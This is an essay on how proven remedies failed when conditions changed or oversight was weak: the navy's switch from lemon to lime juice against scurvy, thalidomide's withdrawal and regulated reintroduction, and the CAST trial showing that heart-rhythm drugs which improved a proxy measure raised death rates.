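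According to Chick, Haslar, the naval hospital near Portsmouth, admitted 1,457 scurvy patients in 1780 and two in total from 1806 to 1810. Other improvements in the sailors' lives may have contributed to the decline, but merchant ships provide a rough comparison. *Observations on Scurvy, Especially with Reference to Its Pathological Anatomy* (1845), a review in a British medical journal, reports that scurvy had practically disappeared from the navy since 1795 or 1796 but was still frequent in the merchant fleet, where the law had only recently required owners to carry a proper supply of preventives.

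### How the cure was lost

Around 1860 the Admiralty switched from Mediterranean lemons to West Indian limes, mainly, according to Cegłowski, because it preferred to buy from British plantations. Hardly anyone would have seen this as a change of medicine. People called the juice of both fruits "lime juice", and botanists classed the two as varieties of one species. Many also believed that citrus prevented scurvy because it was acidic, and by that theory limes should have worked better, since they are more acidic than lemons.

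Fresh lime juice is only about a quarter as potent as fresh lemon juice, and the sailors' juice was not fresh. It had stood for long periods in settling tanks open to the air and passed through copper tubing. Air breaks down vitamin C, and copper speeds this up. When Chick's group tested official army and navy samples during the First World War, they detected no protective effect.

The belief in acidity had some basis. Later experiments showed that acid helps the vitamin survive heating, which is one reason sour juices keep their strength better than boiled cabbage. Acidity was therefore a somewhat useful proxy for potency, but the navy's buyers had no way of knowing where it would fail.

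Nobody noticed the loss, because ships had become faster. Steam shortened most voyages, and sailors got fresh food more often. Scurvy takes four to eight months on a deficient diet to appear, so a crew that reached port after ten weeks would be free of it whether or not their lime juice worked. Even a thousand such voyages without a case would be no evidence about the juice. The navy could go on counting scurvy patients, as it had since Lind's time, but it could no longer tell from the count that the remedy had failed.

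### The Nares expedition and what people concluded from it

Polar expeditions still kept men away from fresh food long enough for scurvy to develop. In 1875 Sir George Nares took two ships, the *Alert* and the *Discovery*, towards the North Pole. Sledging parties set out the following spring. Two men in the polar party had scurvy within days, and half the party was sick within five weeks. They turned back just beyond 83° 20′ north, a record at the time, according to Fort Conger's *British Arctic Expedition*. Scurvy also spread among the ships' crews, and Nares went home a year early. By contrast, the crew of the *Investigator*, which had gone to the Arctic in 1850 with lemon juice, stayed almost free of the disease for two hard years.

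An Admiralty committee blamed Nares for leaving lime juice out of the sledging rations against medical advice, according to a question in Parliament (Hansard, 4 June 1877). In a later debate (Hansard, *Navy Report of the Arctic Committee*), a speaker said Nares had left it out because the juice froze solid, melting it took fuel and time, and sledge parties on earlier expeditions had gone without it and had little or no scurvy. Nares rejected the committee's finding, and diaries show that lime juice did go on the sledges, according to Freeze Frame, an archive of polar photographs.

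The committee's explanation doesn't fit the timing in any case. Men who fell ill within days of leaving the ship must have been short of vitamin C long before they left, during a winter when everyone on board was drinking lime juice daily. Nares's reasoning was sensible, but he didn't know that sledge parties from before 1860 had probably spent the winter on lemon juice, so they could set out with a reserve of vitamin C in their bodies.

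Other people went further and concluded that citrus had never worked. They found support in the Jackson–Harmsworth expedition to Franz Josef Land, in the Arctic, from 1894 to 1897. The men who ate fresh bear meat stayed healthy without lime juice. The crew who remained on the ship preferred tinned and salted meat. They got scurvy, and two of them died, even though a doctor watched each man swallow his daily lime juice.

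Frederick Jackson, the expedition's leader, and the physician Vaughan Harley then experimented on monkeys. They fed one group meat from freshly opened tins and another group meat from tins that had stood open for days. Only the second group developed what looked like scurvy. A third group, which ate the stale meat plus an apple or a banana each day, became less ill. Jackson and Harley concluded that tainted food caused the disease. *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900), a medical journal's report on their work, asks whether lime juice was "a mere fetich", but adds that two or three dozen experiments could not settle such an important question.

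This theory correctly predicted that fresh meat prevents scurvy, because fresh meat contains some vitamin C. It also put explorers in danger. *Nourishing food, clean air and exercise* (Armston-Sheret, 2024) describes how the organisers of Robert Falcon Scott's first Antarctic expedition (1901–04) ruled out salt meat and worried at length about the purity of tinned food. Doctors inspected each tin as it was opened, but scurvy still broke out. It cleared up when the men ate fresh seal and some home-grown cress. For the long sledge journey south, Scott had seal meat boiled repeatedly to make it lighter. This destroyed the vitamin C, and all three men on that journey developed symptoms.

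Scott and four companions died on his last expedition, where the sledging ration contained no vitamin C. Chick had little doubt that they had scurvy at the end. Cegłowski calls the evidence strong but circumstantial, which is fairer, since cold, hunger and exhaustion could explain much of their decline.

### Guinea pigs and lemon juice

The answer to scurvy came from a study of "ship beriberi," which Axel Holst began at the request of the Norwegian government, which was worried about the disease among its sailors. Holst and Theodor Frølich had been working with pigeons and decided to try a mammal. They picked guinea pigs, which happen to be among the few animals that, like people, cannot make their own vitamin C.

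The guinea pigs fed only grain lost weight, their teeth loosened, they bled internally and they died. Holst and Frølich reported in 1907 that this closely resembled human scurvy. Over the next few years they found that fresh cabbage, carrots, cranberries or fruit juice prevented and cured the disease, and that drying or long cooking made vegetables much less effective. Researchers could now test a food in weeks without waiting for sailors to fall ill.

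During the First World War, army doctors in the Middle East reported that their lime juice was useless against scurvy. Chick's group at the Lister Institute in London took up the problem. They gave groups of animals different daily doses of each food and looked for the smallest dose that kept them healthy. This method gave them the figure of one quarter for fresh lime juice, which they published in *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* (1918). One monkey developed severe scurvy on five cubic centimetres of fresh lime juice a day and recovered on the same amount of lemon juice. Alice Henderson Smith, a member of the group, searched the Admiralty's records and found that the *Investigator* had carried lemon juice and Nares's ships lime juice, which explained what had gone wrong on Nares's expedition more than 40 years earlier.

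*Vitamin C fortification* recounts that Albert Szent-Györgyi had isolated the vitamin by 1932, Norman Haworth worked out its structure, and Charles Glen King and W. A. Waugh obtained the same crystals from lemon juice. Chick's group had answered the practical question long before. They didn't know what the substance was or what it did in the body, but they knew that something other than acid was responsible, and they could measure how much of it a juice contained. The navy could have avoided its mistake while knowing far less than the full mechanism.

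### Would retesting have been enough?

The navy's experience after 1795 validated about an ounce a day of lemon juice, prepared and stored in a particular way, rather than citrus in general. Without knowing why something works, nobody can tell which changes to it are harmless. Heating the juice, running it through copper pipes and buying a different fruit all looked like minor supply changes. Early in the eighteenth century, officials in Vienna had made a similar mistake when they sent dried herbs to an army with scurvy in Hungary, where thousands of soldiers died. Late in the nineteenth, well-off parents fed their babies heated cow's milk, which protected them from infection but gave some of them scurvy. Engineers see the same problem when a circuit works on one chip and fails on another.

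The navy's trouble came from a mistaken theory as well as from ignorance. Someone with no idea why lemons worked would have had little reason to trust limes, but the theory about acid gave people one, much as the Hyderabad Commissions gave doctors a reason to ignore the heart. Lind's results with vinegar had already counted against the acid theory.

A strong reply is that the Admiralty should have tested the limes, which would have caught the error without any theory. Suppose a naval surgeon in 1860 had taken ten men with scurvy and chosen five by lot to get the old lemon juice, while the other five got the new lime juice. If exactly the five on lemon juice had recovered, the probability of that split occurring by chance would have been 1 in 252. The trial would have taken a few weeks. Lind had already shown how to run one, and he gave no theoretical reason for the six treatments he chose.

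But someone has to recognise a change before they can decide to test it. The Admiralty might have thought of testing a new fruit, but it is unlikely to have ordered a trial because a supplier had fitted a new pipe. Testing the juice sailors receive, from the cask and at regular intervals, avoids this problem because nobody has to guess which changes matter.

A harder problem is that a failed test doesn't show why the remedy failed. The navy got bad results from Lind's syrup and later from Nares's lime juice, and both times people lost faith in citrus when they should have suspected the processing or the fruit. A trial of lime juice against no treatment would have encouraged the same mistake. The surgeon's trial avoids it by also testing the original remedy, which is possible only while somebody still has a supply and knows that it differs from the lime juice.

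By 1930 explorers were better at preventing scurvy. Augustine Courtauld spent seven months isolated in Greenland, where his only source of vitamin C was a dessertspoonful a day of carefully preserved lemon juice. He stayed in perfect health. Researchers later tested the juice he brought back to England and found that it had kept its full strength.

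## The same drug released twice: thalidomide

Thalidomide is a sedative that causes severe birth defects if a woman takes it early in pregnancy. Chemie Grünenthal, a West German company, put it on sale in 1957 and withdrew it in 1961, after it had harmed more than 10,000 children. The FDA approved it in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, although researchers still couldn't explain its benefits or its harm. Unlike the navy's scurvy remedy, which failed because it had changed without anyone noticing, thalidomide was the same molecule in both releases. The main difference was the oversight, but the comparison isn't perfect because the patients were different too.

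### A sleeping pill with no lethal dose

According to *Thalidomide* (Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues, 2018), Grünenthal's chemists were looking for an antibiotic. The compound was useless against bacteria but put about 60% of patients to sleep. It was attractive because it seemed safe. Barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills, could kill in overdose, but the company's researchers could not find a dose of thalidomide that killed a mouse.

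*The History of Thalidomide* gives the probable reason. The drug hardly dissolves in water, so little reached the animals' blood, and the researchers never measured how much did. George Somers, chief pharmacologist at the British distributor, suspected poor absorption from the start. He later tested very finely ground thalidomide in sugar solution and was shocked to find it highly toxic to mice. Grünenthal had just begun selling a similar preparation as a sedative for children.

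The evidence that the drug worked was also poor. Ruthenberg (2016), in *About the Futile Dream of an Entirely Riskless and Fully Effective Remedy*, describes a test that used eight mice in a cage hung from a spring. When the mice moved, a wire dipped into acid and an electric current produced hydrogen. The researchers counted the mice as asleep once the flow of gas had halved, so the drug could pass without putting any mouse to sleep. An early clinical report covered 300 patients, with no placebo group and no mention of how long they had taken the drug. Grünenthal needed no formal permission for its trials on people.

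Nobody gave thalidomide to a pregnant animal of any species before Grünenthal sold it, although people often blame the disaster on mice being less sensitive to the drug than humans are. The company maintains that it followed the standards of the time, and *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) treats the question as unsettled. An earlier test of another sedative, meprobamate, counts against the company. Two years before Grünenthal published its animal results, meprobamate's developer had reported feeding the drug to rats, mating them and examining the young. A similar test of thalidomide might not have produced deformed limbs, since rat embryos more often die in the womb, but small litters would have been a warning.

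Grünenthal advertised thalidomide as completely safe, and it went on sale in 46 countries. Because it also relieved nausea, doctors gave it to women with morning sickness. By 1960 it accounted for almost half of the company's turnover. When a neurologist asked in October 1959 about nerve damage in long-term users, Grünenthal answered that "no such side effects have come to our notice". Doctors and pharmacists had by then been reporting side effects for six months, including cold and tingling hands and feet. In April 1960 Grünenthal warned in an internal document that "everything must be done to avoid prescription enforcement".

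### Why the cause took years to find

The first child known to have been harmed by thalidomide was born without ears at Christmas 1956, before the drug's launch. Her father worked for Grünenthal and had brought samples home for his pregnant wife. Almost five years passed before anyone identified the drug as the cause.

The timing made it hard to connect thalidomide with birth defects. The drug damages an embryo's limbs and organs if the woman takes it between about 20 and 36 days after fertilisation, when many women don't yet know they are pregnant. A single 50 mg tablet can be enough, and by the birth, about eight months later, the mother may well have forgotten taking one sleeping pill. Women who took the drug only later in pregnancy usually had babies who looked healthy. As late as April 1962, Josef Warkany, a leading expert on birth defects, doubted that thalidomide was responsible, because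 some mothers who had taken it had normal children and some mothers of affected children said they had never taken it. Some of the mothers who said this had taken it unknowingly, in mixtures that weren't labelled as containing it.

Doctors also had no central office to report such births to, and each of them saw only a few. How large the epidemic looked depended on which defects people counted. Lenz and Knapp (1962), in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie*, put the affected share of newborns in Hamburg at 0.17%. If about 1.5% of babies ordinarily have some abnormality, a count of all abnormalities would have risen by only about a ninth. The rise was much larger for missing or shortened long bones alone. By August 1961 Widukind Lenz, a Hamburg paediatrician, estimated that these defects had become ten times as common in his city, and probably a hundred times as common in some towns further west.

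Lenz was certain there was a single cause. When he asked one family about new drugs, they listed ten, but not Contergan, Grünenthal's brand of thalidomide. Another paediatrician, Weicker, found Contergan in five of his 20 cases but dropped the idea because someone had told him that Americans used the drug widely and had no such births. His reasoning was sound, but the drug was not on sale in the United States. In November Lenz visited two more families and learned that both mothers had taken Contergan. Weicker then rechecked his cases, which had grown in number, and found 34 mothers who had used it. Lenz telephoned Grünenthal on 15 November. A newspaper published his suspicions on the 26th, and the company withdrew the drug the next day.

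William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, had worked it out five months earlier. Between 4 May and 8 June 1961, three babies with similar limb defects were born at his hospital. The hospital had about 4,000 births a year, so this was roughly one in every 130 births during that period, and he had never seen a case there before. The mothers' notes had only one drug in common, a brand of thalidomide. His hospital stopped using it on 13 June. McBride also warned the distributor's local staff, but the London office received his report only on 21 November. He twice asked a professor of pharmacology to test the drug on animals, but the professor thought the evidence was too weak to justify the cost.

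Somers ran that test once the drug was off the market. He gave thalidomide to pregnant rabbits and in April 1962, about five months after he began, reported that their young had deformed limbs.

### Frances Kelsey and the 1962 law

Richardson-Merrell applied to the FDA in September 1960 to sell thalidomide in the United States. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month before. Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* explains that under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a drug if it heard nothing from the FDA within 60 days. Kelsey later recalled that at least one drug had reached the market this way, according to Smithsonian Magazine. But a reviewer could declare an application incomplete, which forced the company to resubmit it and restarted the 60 days, and Kelsey did this repeatedly.

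At first Kelsey had no evidence of birth defects. She objected that the application offered doctors' testimonials in place of data. Her husband, also a pharmacologist, wrote of the claim that thalidomide had no lethal dose, "No other substance can make that claim" (UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*). In February 1961 Kelsey read a British doctor's letter about nerve damage in patients who had taken the drug for more than a year, and she became concerned about its effects in pregnancy as well. Richardson-Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

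Kelsey was right to refuse approval, and she didn't need a theory of how the drug worked to do so. She was also lucky that thalidomide caused nerve damage in adults that doctors could see. Without it, a better-prepared application might have succeeded before anyone knew that the drug caused birth defects.

Her refusal didn't protect everyone. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012) reports that the company had already given thalidomide to 1,200 American doctors, and links 17 American births to the drug. Ray Nulsen, an Ohio obstetrician, put his name to an article that the company's medical director had written about the drug's use in late pregnancy. Nulsen had also given it to women earlier in pregnancy, and he delivered more than a dozen babies who were stillborn or had the typical defects. If he had been running a real trial, he might have discovered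 the harm before Lenz and McBride did.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since the late 1950s, mainly about prices. After thalidomide, Congress unanimously passed amendments to the 1938 law in October 1962. A company now had to prove with well-controlled studies that its drug was effective as well as safe, and it could not sell the drug until the FDA approved it. After approval, the company had to report serious side effects, and the FDA could order the drug off the market. Trial participants had to give informed consent.

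The phases of drug trials come from the FDA's 1963 regulations, not from the law itself. Before any human trial, a company must show the FDA animal data suggesting that the drug is reasonably safe for people. In phase 1, investigators give it to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find out which doses they tolerate. In phase 2, they give it to up to a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. Phase 3 trials include hundreds or thousands of patients and provide the main evidence for approval. The trials are a staged rollout, since a bad result in any phase can stop the next.

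The best-known part of the law, proof of effectiveness, would not have stopped thalidomide, which was a good sedative. Bigger trials would not have helped either if they left out pregnant women. If 3,000 adults take a drug unharmed, we can use the rule of three to put a limit on the risk to adults, but we learn nothing about the risk to embryos. Some reports suggest that one thalidomide tablet taken at the wrong time harms up to half of pregnancies. At that rate, the chance that five exposed pregnancies would all be unharmed is 1 in 32, so even a very small study of pregnancies, including one in rabbits, could have found the harm.

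### The second release

A physician named Sheskin reported in 1965 giving thalidomide as a sedative to a patient with erythema nodosum leprosum, a painful inflammatory complication of leprosy. The patient's skin lesions cleared within three days. In later double-blind trials, according to the FDA (1998), the lesions improved in at least 70–80% of patients on thalidomide and about 25% of those on placebo. The agency approved thalidomide for this use in July 1998.

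Researchers had proposed dozens of theories about the birth defects and had some evidence about the drug's effects on inflammation and blood vessels, but they had not found the molecule that thalidomide binds to. They did know whom the drug endangered and when, and Celgene, the new manufacturer, used this knowledge to design the System for Thalidomide Education and Prescribing Safety (S.T.E.P.S.).

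Every doctor, pharmacist and patient involved had to register. A woman who could become pregnant had to use two reliable forms of contraception at once and have a negative pregnancy test in the 24 hours before starting treatment. She took further tests weekly for the first month and then monthly, or every two weeks if her cycles were irregular. A pharmacist could not fill her prescription without the doctor's written report of a negative test, and no prescription could cover more than a month. Men had to use condoms with women of childbearing age, because nobody knew whether the drug got into semen. Patients also had to answer a confidential survey about whether they were following the rules. *S.T.E.P.S* (Zeldis, Williams and colleagues, 1999) said that Celgene would change the programme if the results called for it.

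Contraception has to prevent most of the harm. A pregnancy test becomes reliable about two weeks after fertilisation, and the dangerous period begins on day 20, so a weekly test should catch most pregnancies just in time, but a monthly test may not. A woman on monthly tests who tested negative ten days after conceiving would not be tested again until day 38, when the dangerous period was over. If her cycles were regular, a missed period could warn her sooner, but she would have to act on it.

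*Thalidomide use in the US* (Uhl et al., 2006) reviewed the programme's records from September 1998 to the end of 2004. About 124,000 patients had registered, including roughly 6,000 women who could become pregnant. Seventy-two of these women had a positive pregnancy test, but 69 of the results were false positives. Two of the other three women had become pregnant before they received the drug. The third became pregnant during treatment, after an initial negative test. She stopped taking thalidomide when a later test was positive, and she miscarried.

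One pregnancy among 6,000 women is a very good result, though the underlying rate could have been as high as about 1 in 1,270, with the low count due to chance. There was no comparison group. At the pill's typical failure rate of 7% a year, about 200 of 6,000 healthy women relying on it alone for six months might have become pregnant. But from mid-2001 more than 88% of thalidomide use was for cancer, and cancer and its treatment make pregnancy less likely. S.T.E.P.S. was probably responsible for much of the good result, but we can't tell from these records how much. The false alarms were an acceptable drawback. When real pregnancies are this rare, even an accurate test produces mostly false positives.

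### Brazil

Brazil suspended sales of thalidomide in 1962 but approved it for the same leprosy complication in 1965, long before the United States did. Brazil had no specific rules for controlling the drug until the 1990s. *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil* (de Jesus, Santana and Leite, 2020) lists 33 affected Brazilian children born between 1969 and 1995. Three more cases followed in 2005 and 2006. In one, the woman had taken her husband's leprosy medicine before she knew she was pregnant. In another, a 17-year-old had taken tablets prescribed for her mother's cancer.

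A rule that applies only to registered patients cannot prevent this. Warnings on the packet also failed. *Molecular Mechanisms of the Teratogenic Effects of Thalidomide* (Asatsuma-Okumura, Ito and Handa, 2020) reports that people who couldn't read well took the symbol for "do not use in pregnancy" to mean the tablets were contraceptives.

Since 2011 Brazil's written rules have been much like those of S.T.E.P.S. They require registered prescribers, signed forms, contraception, pregnancy tests and a limit of 30 days' supply. They also call for a national patient register, but the health ministry had not built one when de Jesus and colleagues wrote. Only a pharmacist may dispense the drug, yet a national survey in 2015 found that just 43% of primary health centres had a pharmacist in charge. Between 2014 and 2016 officials found some centres dispensing thalidomide without accreditation, although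 the number fell.

Vianna, Lopez-Camelo and colleagues (2011), in *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*, examined whether affected births were becoming more common. In a network of 56 hospitals, they counted babies born with the kinds of limb defect that thalidomide causes. From 1982 to 1999 there were 152 in 793,177 births, or 1.92 per 10,000. From 2000 to 2008, when doctors were using the drug for more diseases, there were 109 in 352,037, or 3.10 per 10,000.

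Part of the increase may not be real. As prenatal diagnosis improved, doctors sent more women carrying affected babies to specialist hospitals, some of which belonged to the network. Without those hospitals, the rate still rises by 37%, from 1.59 to 2.18. A rough calculation from the published margins of error gives about a 1 in 18 chance of a gap this large if nothing had changed. The increase is therefore uncertain, and Vianna and colleagues go slightly too far in saying that it disappears.

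The defects they counted are also only a proxy, since several genetic conditions cause them too. When the researchers looked closely at 16 such babies, they ruled out thalidomide in seven, lacked information on seven, and suspected it in two, whose mothers both denied taking it. Regional differences are better evidence. The rate hardly changed in the south, where leprosy is less common, and a later national study found more of these births where the government had distributed more thalidomide.

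Brazilian officials learned of five pregnancies exposed to the drug between 2015 and 2018. Without a register, nobody knows how many Brazilian women were taking thalidomide or how many exposed pregnancies went unreported, so a proper comparison with the American figure is impossible. The patients also differed, as most Americans in S.T.E.P.S. had cancer and only 5% were women who could become pregnant. Weaker control therefore does not fully explain Brazil's worse record, although it clearly explains the borrowed tablets.

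### Cereblon and SALL4

In 2010 Hiroshi Handa's group in Tokyo found that thalidomide binds to cereblon, a protein in a complex that marks other proteins for destruction. The researchers found it by fixing the drug to tiny beads and looking for proteins that stuck to it. They then gave zebrafish and chick embryos an altered cereblon that thalidomide cannot bind. This reversed the drug's effects, which is strong evidence that cereblon is involved in the harm.

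Later work showed that thalidomide sticks cereblon to proteins it doesn't normally bind, which causes the cell to destroy them. Lenalidomide, a close relative of thalidomide, works against the blood cancer multiple myeloma mostly by causing the destruction of two such proteins, Ikaros and Aiolos. In 2018 Katherine Donovan, Eric Fischer and colleagues treated human embryonic stem cells with thalidomide and two of its relatives. The only protein that disappeared under all three drugs was SALL4, which helps control limb growth. People born with a faulty copy of the SALL4 gene can have limb defects that doctors have mistaken for the effects of thalidomide.

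These findings partly explain why results in mice were misleading. Mouse cereblon differs from the human version at a position that matters for the gluing. But mice with a humanised cereblon did not develop limb defects, although some of their fetuses died. Donovan's group found that mouse SALL4 differs too, and that the drug could destroy it only after they altered both proteins. In 2020, Asatsuma-Okumura and colleagues still called rodents' resistance a mystery. Other proteins may also contribute to the birth defects.

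Selling only one of thalidomide's two mirror-image forms would not have made the drug safe, because each form turns into the other in the body. Many people believed it would have, thinking that one form caused sleep and the other caused the birth defects. They were partly right, since the form blamed for the defects binds cereblon about ten times as strongly. But the forms convert with half-lives of under 20 minutes in the presence of a common blood protein, so a patient who swallowed only the "safe" form would soon have had both in her blood.

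Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues conclude that researchers should understand what a drug binds to before it reaches the market. This advice would have been hopeless in 1957, because researchers took another 53 years to find cereblon, the protein thalidomide binds to, whereas Somers needed about five months to find the harm in rabbits. The advice is more useful now, because companies designing new drugs that work through cereblon can check early whether a candidate also destroys SALL4. So far, knowing the mechanism has helped more with these new drugs than with the safety of thalidomide, which still depends on keeping it away from pregnant women.

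### The harm nobody had listed

S.T.E.P.S. had an unusually easy task. Its designers knew what the harm was, which patients were at risk and roughly which days of pregnancy were dangerous, and they had a cheap test to identify those patients. An overseer who approves something new and unexplained usually has neither this knowledge nor such a test.

Thalidomide's second release also brought an unfamiliar harm, blood clots. In its 1998 announcement, the FDA warned of birth defects, nerve damage, drowsiness and dizziness, but not of clots. Guideline Central's *Thalidomide (Thalomid) Drug Information* describes a later trial in which 22.5% of patients taking thalidomide with dexamethasone, a steroid, had clots in their veins, compared with 4.9% of those taking dexamethasone alone. That is about one extra patient with a clot for every six treated. Pregnancy tests could not reveal this risk, and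 measuring it required a controlled trial.

The new danger is related to a change in who was taking the drug. Until 2006, when the FDA approved thalidomide for myeloma, it was approved only for the leprosy complication, but American doctors were already using it mostly for cancer. Jonathan Zittrain's worry that unexplained things can cause trouble in combination may apply here, but the trial can't show whether it does, because no group took thalidomide alone.

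One part of S.T.E.P.S., registering patients and tracking outcomes, could have helped in 1957, when nobody knew what to look for. Suppose Grünenthal had registered the first 50 pregnant women who took the drug and recorded how their babies fared. McBride reported severe abnormalities in almost 20% of such births, so about ten of the 50 babies would have been affected, when fewer than one would normally be expected. The company could have known of the danger before the end of 1958. About ten children would still have been harmed, which is why animal tests should come first, but thousands of others would have escaped harm.

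The register would have worked because the harm was obvious at birth, but it would have missed damage that appears in middle age. According to Vargesson, very few researchers have looked for late effects in adult survivors, so thalidomide may have done more harm than anyone has counted.

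## Heart rhythm drugs that improved the test result and raised the death rate

Thalidomide did so much damage partly because nobody had looked for the harm. Doctors made a different mistake with encainide and flecainide, two drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. In the 1980s they gave these drugs to heart attack survivors and had a clear and reasonable explanation of why this should save lives. Then a large randomised trial found that the drugs more than doubled the death rate.

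### Why the drugs should have worked

After a heart attack, many patients have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Those with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, often of ventricular fibrillation, the quivering that Goodman Levy set off in cats with chloroform and adrenaline. Cardiologists thought a badly timed extra beat could start fibrillation. If so, a drug that removed the extra beats should prevent some of the deaths.

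The drugs did suppress extra heartbeats. *Effect of Flecainide in Idiopathic Premature Ventricular Contractions and the Induced Cardiomyopathy* describes a 1983 study of 35 patients in which a single injection of flecainide suppressed every extra beat for one to 24 hours. The FDA approved flecainide in 1985 for sustained ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm. Doctors also prescribed drugs of this kind to heart attack survivors whose extra beats caused few or no symptoms. The statisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets later estimated that more than 200,000 Americans a year took these drugs.

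According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, especially in people with diseased hearts. Researchers had also tested whether suppressing extra beats prevented deaths, but Wiki Journal Club describes their trials as too small to settle the question.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After an encouraging pilot study, the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute paid for a trial large enough to compare death rates. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in June 1987 at 27 centres and aimed to enrol 4,400 patients, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a copy of its registry entry. Patients had survived a heart attack six days to two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour on a portable recorder.

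The doctors first tried the drugs openly on each patient and adjusted the dose. Patients could continue only if a drug suppressed their extra beats. The investigators then randomly assigned each remaining patient to a drug or a matching placebo, without telling the patient or the doctor which it was.

In April 1989 the trial's safety board found that 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died so far, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) gives the final count for 1,498 patients, followed for ten months on average.

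| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% on the drugs and 3.5% on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. If the drugs had made no difference, chance would produce such an uneven split less than once in 1,000 trials.

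The investigators continued with a third drug, moricizine, in a second phase. During the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 on placebo or no treatment, and this phase ended early too.

### What the run-in ruled out

Every patient in the comparison had already responded during the run-in, when the drugs suppressed their extra beats as cardiologists wanted. The half who stayed on the drug still died more often than the half who came off it. When a treatment fails, its supporters can often argue that it never reached its target because the dose was too low or the patients were of a kind who don't respond. The run-in made that argument very difficult here.

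The run-in may even have made the drugs look safer than they were. Patients who died or got worse while doctors were adjusting the dose never entered the comparison, and moricizine did most of its harm in the first two weeks.

Without a comparison group, doctors would have had little chance of noticing the harm, because the drugs caused the same kind of death they were supposed to prevent. A doctor who treated 20 such patients for ten months would expect one or two deaths with the drugs and perhaps one without. William McBride could recognise three babies with rare limb defects as something new, but a sudden death after a heart attack looks like a result of the disease. Non-fatal problems gave no warning either. Echt and colleagues found that these, including fainting, angina and repeat heart attacks, were about equally common in both groups.

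Comparing the treated patients with heart attack survivors in earlier studies would also have been misleading, making encainide and flecainide look less dangerous than they were, and perhaps harmless. *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1991) reports that only 3.9% of CAST's placebo patients died within a year, a low rate compared with those studies. This may be because people whose extra beats respond to drugs have healthier hearts to begin with.

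In 1991 Echt and colleagues could not say how the drugs killed. The usual explanation now is that the drugs slow the electrical signal that makes the heart contract. In a heart with scars or a poor blood supply, the slowed signal can keep circling back into muscle that is ready to contract again. This explanation fits the evidence fairly well, but doctors may have relied on it too much. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts the warning against flecainide for patients like those in CAST, but argues that doctors were wrong to extend the warning to many other heart conditions, for which they had no direct data.

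### When a proxy measure can be trusted

Extra beats per hour were a proxy measure for the risk of sudden death. Improving a proxy reliably improves the outcome only if the proxy causes the outcome and the treatment affects the outcome in no other way. If extra beats are only a symptom of a damaged heart, removing them does not help the heart.

A made-up example shows how a treatment can fail even when the proxy really is a cause. Take 1,000 patients with frequent extra beats, of whom 6% would die within a year if untreated. Suppose that removing the beats lowers a patient's risk to 2%, and that a drug removes them in 80% of patients. The expected number of deaths falls from 60 to

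800 × 0.02 + 200 × 0.06 = 28.

Suppose the drug also adds 5 percentage points to every patient's risk in another way, such as by slowing the electrical signal. That means 50 more deaths, for a total of 78. Deaths have risen by 30%, even though the extra beats have gone in four patients out of five.

Someone who studied only the treated patients would still think the theory was right. Of those whose extra beats disappeared, 7% die, compared with 11% of the rest. The proxy predicts death as well as before, even though the drug is killing people.

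In general, the change in a patient's average risk is

d − s × b,

where s is the share of patients whose proxy improves, b is how much the improvement lowers their risk, and d is the risk that the treatment adds by other routes. A study that measures only the proxy provides an estimate of s. Researchers might guess b from how much more often untreated patients with extra beats die, but the guess will be too high if the beats are partly a symptom. The study provides no information about d. In CAST the run-in pushed s close to 1, so the difference in death rates is roughly d − b, or 4.8 percentage points. The extra beats may have been harmless and the drugs quite dangerous, or the beats may have been dangerous and the drugs much more so. The trial can't distinguish these, but patients should avoid the drugs either way.

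In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice gave a formal version of the second condition. Once researchers know a patient's proxy result, knowing which treatment the patient received should not change their estimate of the outcome:

P(death | proxy, treatment) = P(death | proxy).

The made-up drug fails this test because patients without extra beats have a 2% risk if they never took it and a 7% risk if they did. But checking the condition requires data on deaths as well as the proxy, and people use a proxy to avoid having to collect data on deaths. Researchers can collect both for existing treatments and hope the next one behaves similarly. This is reasonable for a drug closely related to one they have already tested, but much less so for a drug that acts in a new way.

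Optimisation makes the problem worse. A company that screens hundreds of compounds and keeps the one that best suppresses extra beats selects for a high s, but nothing in the screen keeps d low. The same applies to any search that optimises a proxy, including training an AI system to score well on safety benchmarks, which are proxies for safe behaviour.

### What waiting for the real outcome costs

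Doctors shouldn't always wait for data on deaths before using a drug. Many people with HIV would have died if doctors had waited for the trial that tested whether indinavir, one of the first protease inhibitors, prevented AIDS and death. Around 1995, AIDS was killing about 50,000 Americans a year. The FDA approved indinavir in 1996, mainly because it reduced the amount of HIV in patients' blood and raised their counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. The trial, published the following year, followed 1,156 patients. Of those who took indinavir with two older drugs, 6% developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% of those who took only the older drugs.

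Similarly, the FDA approved imatinib, a drug for chronic myeloid leukaemia, in 2001 because patients' blood counts returned to normal and their cancerous cells became scarcer. More than 80% of the patients who started on imatinib in its main trial were alive ten years later, a far better survival rate than doctors had previously expected with this disease.

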